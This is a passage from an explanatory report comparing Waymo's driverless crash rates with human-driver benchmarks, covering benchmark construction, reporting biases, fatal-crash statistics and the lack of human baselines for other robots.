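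Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed reaction times like those in rules for lane-keeping systems. People react faster or slower depending on how a situation develops, and it is often unclear when to start timing the reaction. NIEON handles this better, but its developers still choose how good a driver it represents. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how changing one number in the reaction-time formula makes the model stricter or more lenient, much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that results under Regulation No. 157 depend on the driver model, the test criteria and how the evaluator reduces each scenario to a few numbers. Any claim that a system beats a model driver should therefore include the model's settings.

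### Crash rates on public roads

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes crash rates for these "rider-only" miles next to estimates for human drivers in the same places. The rates below are per million miles.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
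|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals only in charts. The intervals in the table are based on the roughly 3, 183 and 80 crashes that its figures imply. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

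The website updates *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covers 56.7 million miles. In that study, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The website's newer figures use the same methods but haven't been peer-reviewed.

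The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's method comes from a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways, to match the streets in the comparison.

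Waymo's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate it is compared with should also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash, but both vehicles contributed miles to the total. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make Waymo look much worse.

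Crash rates also differ within a city. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most, which are often denser than average.

The last step corrects for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true rate is the reported rate divided by 0.68. This raises the human rate for injury crashes from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers from 74% to 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if people under-report those too, the reductions in the table for those outcomes are too small.

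The choice of benchmark strongly affects the reported reduction. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco (90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix), even though its cars have more injury crashes per mile there.

### One crash rate, two benchmarks

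The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has published a lower benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| IIHS's | 1.27 | 0.67 | 47% |

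Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's benchmark should therefore be closer to the risk a human driver would face on the same trips.

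The 47% figure understates Waymo's safety because it compares a broad count of Waymo's injury crashes with a narrow count of human ones. Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported to the police, such as those where someone complained of pain but left the scene. By their count, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco between 2022 and 2024, which is 76% below the human rate they used.

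Insurance claims allow a cleaner comparison of two baselines. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the company worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Although the percentages are close, the injury figures imply that the newest cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average.

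### Unequal reporting rules

Under a federal order that began in 2021, automated vehicle companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers usually have to tell the police only about an injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a minor crash in which a car scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A 2025 amendment brought the damage thresholds closer together, but companies still have stronger reasons than individuals to report everything.

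To make the two sides comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the reports that all operators filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

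Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%.

The result depends heavily on that judgement about reporting. The table uses the same human rate throughout.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
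|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Counting every scrape is unfair to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be cautious, and data on police involvement support their decision. Across all operators, police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

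Human crash records are also uneven. Waymo's reduction for all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests the gap may come from inconsistent reporting. About 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so many minor crashes around San Francisco probably never entered the records. This makes human drivers there look safer than they are. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, $300, may explain part of the gap.

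### Blame and empty cars

Crash rates per mile include crashes that other drivers caused. Including them suits a study of overall safety, because a car can sometimes prevent such a crash by reacting well. A car that brakes abruptly could also cause others to hit it and still appear blameless.

Teoh and colleagues found little sign of this. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

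They based that judgement on descriptions written by the company, which may not make clear when the automated car hit the other vehicle. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to extract details from operators' crash descriptions and compared them with the recorded position of the damage. The damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only seven of them.

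Jang therefore used the damage records to determine which car hit the other. For every 100 fairly severe rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car, there were about 12 in which the automated car hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it measures only the mix of crashes, so a company's result would be the same if its cars had twice as many crashes of every kind.

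Part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes reflects the fact that some of its taxis had no one inside to injure. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang looked at driverless crashes that caused at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and found that 28% involved an injury of any kind, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the automated car had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, unless empty taxis add to total traffic.

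### Different roads, weather and hours

Waymo's benchmark accounts for location but not for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. This probably biases the comparison against Waymo if its cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

Differences in road speed may bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes. Crashes on slower roads are usually milder, and neither benchmark adjusts for the speed limit directly. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, so the results don't measure how safely its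 cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

### Too few miles for fatal crashes

Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human rate.

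Waymo's current total is twice that, but its website combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined category is more informative because it includes more crashes than deaths alone, but the 95% reduction is still based on only about three crashes. The count also leaves out any crash for which Waymo hasn't yet obtained the police report. The result is strong evidence that serious crashes are much rarer than with human drivers, but not that deaths are 95% rarer.

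### Who supplies the figures

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies that compare its vehicles with human drivers. The company defends the studies by pointing to peer review, public crash reports and data files that let others repeat the calculations. The crash reports are compulsory, and NHTSA can investigate a company that fails to file them.

Mileage is harder to check, because companies don't have to publish it. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) describes the same problem for driver-assistance systems, where researchers have to rely on figures that manufacturers volunteer. Teoh and colleagues chose their own method for selecting crashes and built their own human benchmark, but they also used Waymo's mileage. An error in that mileage is unlikely to overturn their result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to hide a crash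 rate as high as that of human drivers.

Voluntary disclosure also limits what anyone can conclude about the industry. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, but couldn't calculate a crash rate. Waymo's results therefore can't be taken as representative of other companies.

### The average driver as a standard

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog called that bar "way too low" in a headline, and Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a system safe. They still consider the average driver a legitimate baseline because it reflects how people actually drive. The average driver is the right baseline for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid if Waymo's cars replaced typical human driving.

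A sober, attentive driver is a better standard for judging whether an automated vehicle should have avoided a particular crash. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive. A model of such a driver, like NIEON, provides a standard for single emergencies but not a crash rate per mile.

### Why other robots lack a human baseline

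The driving comparison relies on records that governments and insurers collected over decades for other purposes. Police record crashes nationwide, though their rules and formats vary widely by state, and agencies estimate how far people drive on each type of road. Surveys and insurance data show how many crashes the police miss. Automated cars do nearly the same job as human drivers on the same streets, so a mile is a reasonable unit for both.

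To compare the robot arm that carries a bowl past a glass with people, an evaluator would need to know how often people break a glass during the same task. Households don't record how many glasses they break or how many times someone carries a bowl past one without an accident. Hospital records could help with serious burns or cuts, but they would give only the number of injuries, not how often people did the tasks that can cause them.

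Factories have better records of injuries and working hours, but an hour is a poor unit for comparing a person with a robot. A robot may work behind a fence all day or next to people for ten minutes, and the risk to people depends mainly on how often they come within its reach. The robot may also take over only the easiest part of a job, which would make it look safer than the worker who used to do all of it.

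Evaluators could collect a small human baseline themselves by asking people to carry the bowl past the glass in the same arrangements the robot faces, once by hand and once by controlling the arm remotely. The remote trials would show how much of the failure rate comes from the arm's hardware and how much from the policy. A few hundred trials would be enough to compare rates of common accidents, such as knocked-over glasses, but far too few to compare rates of serious injury.
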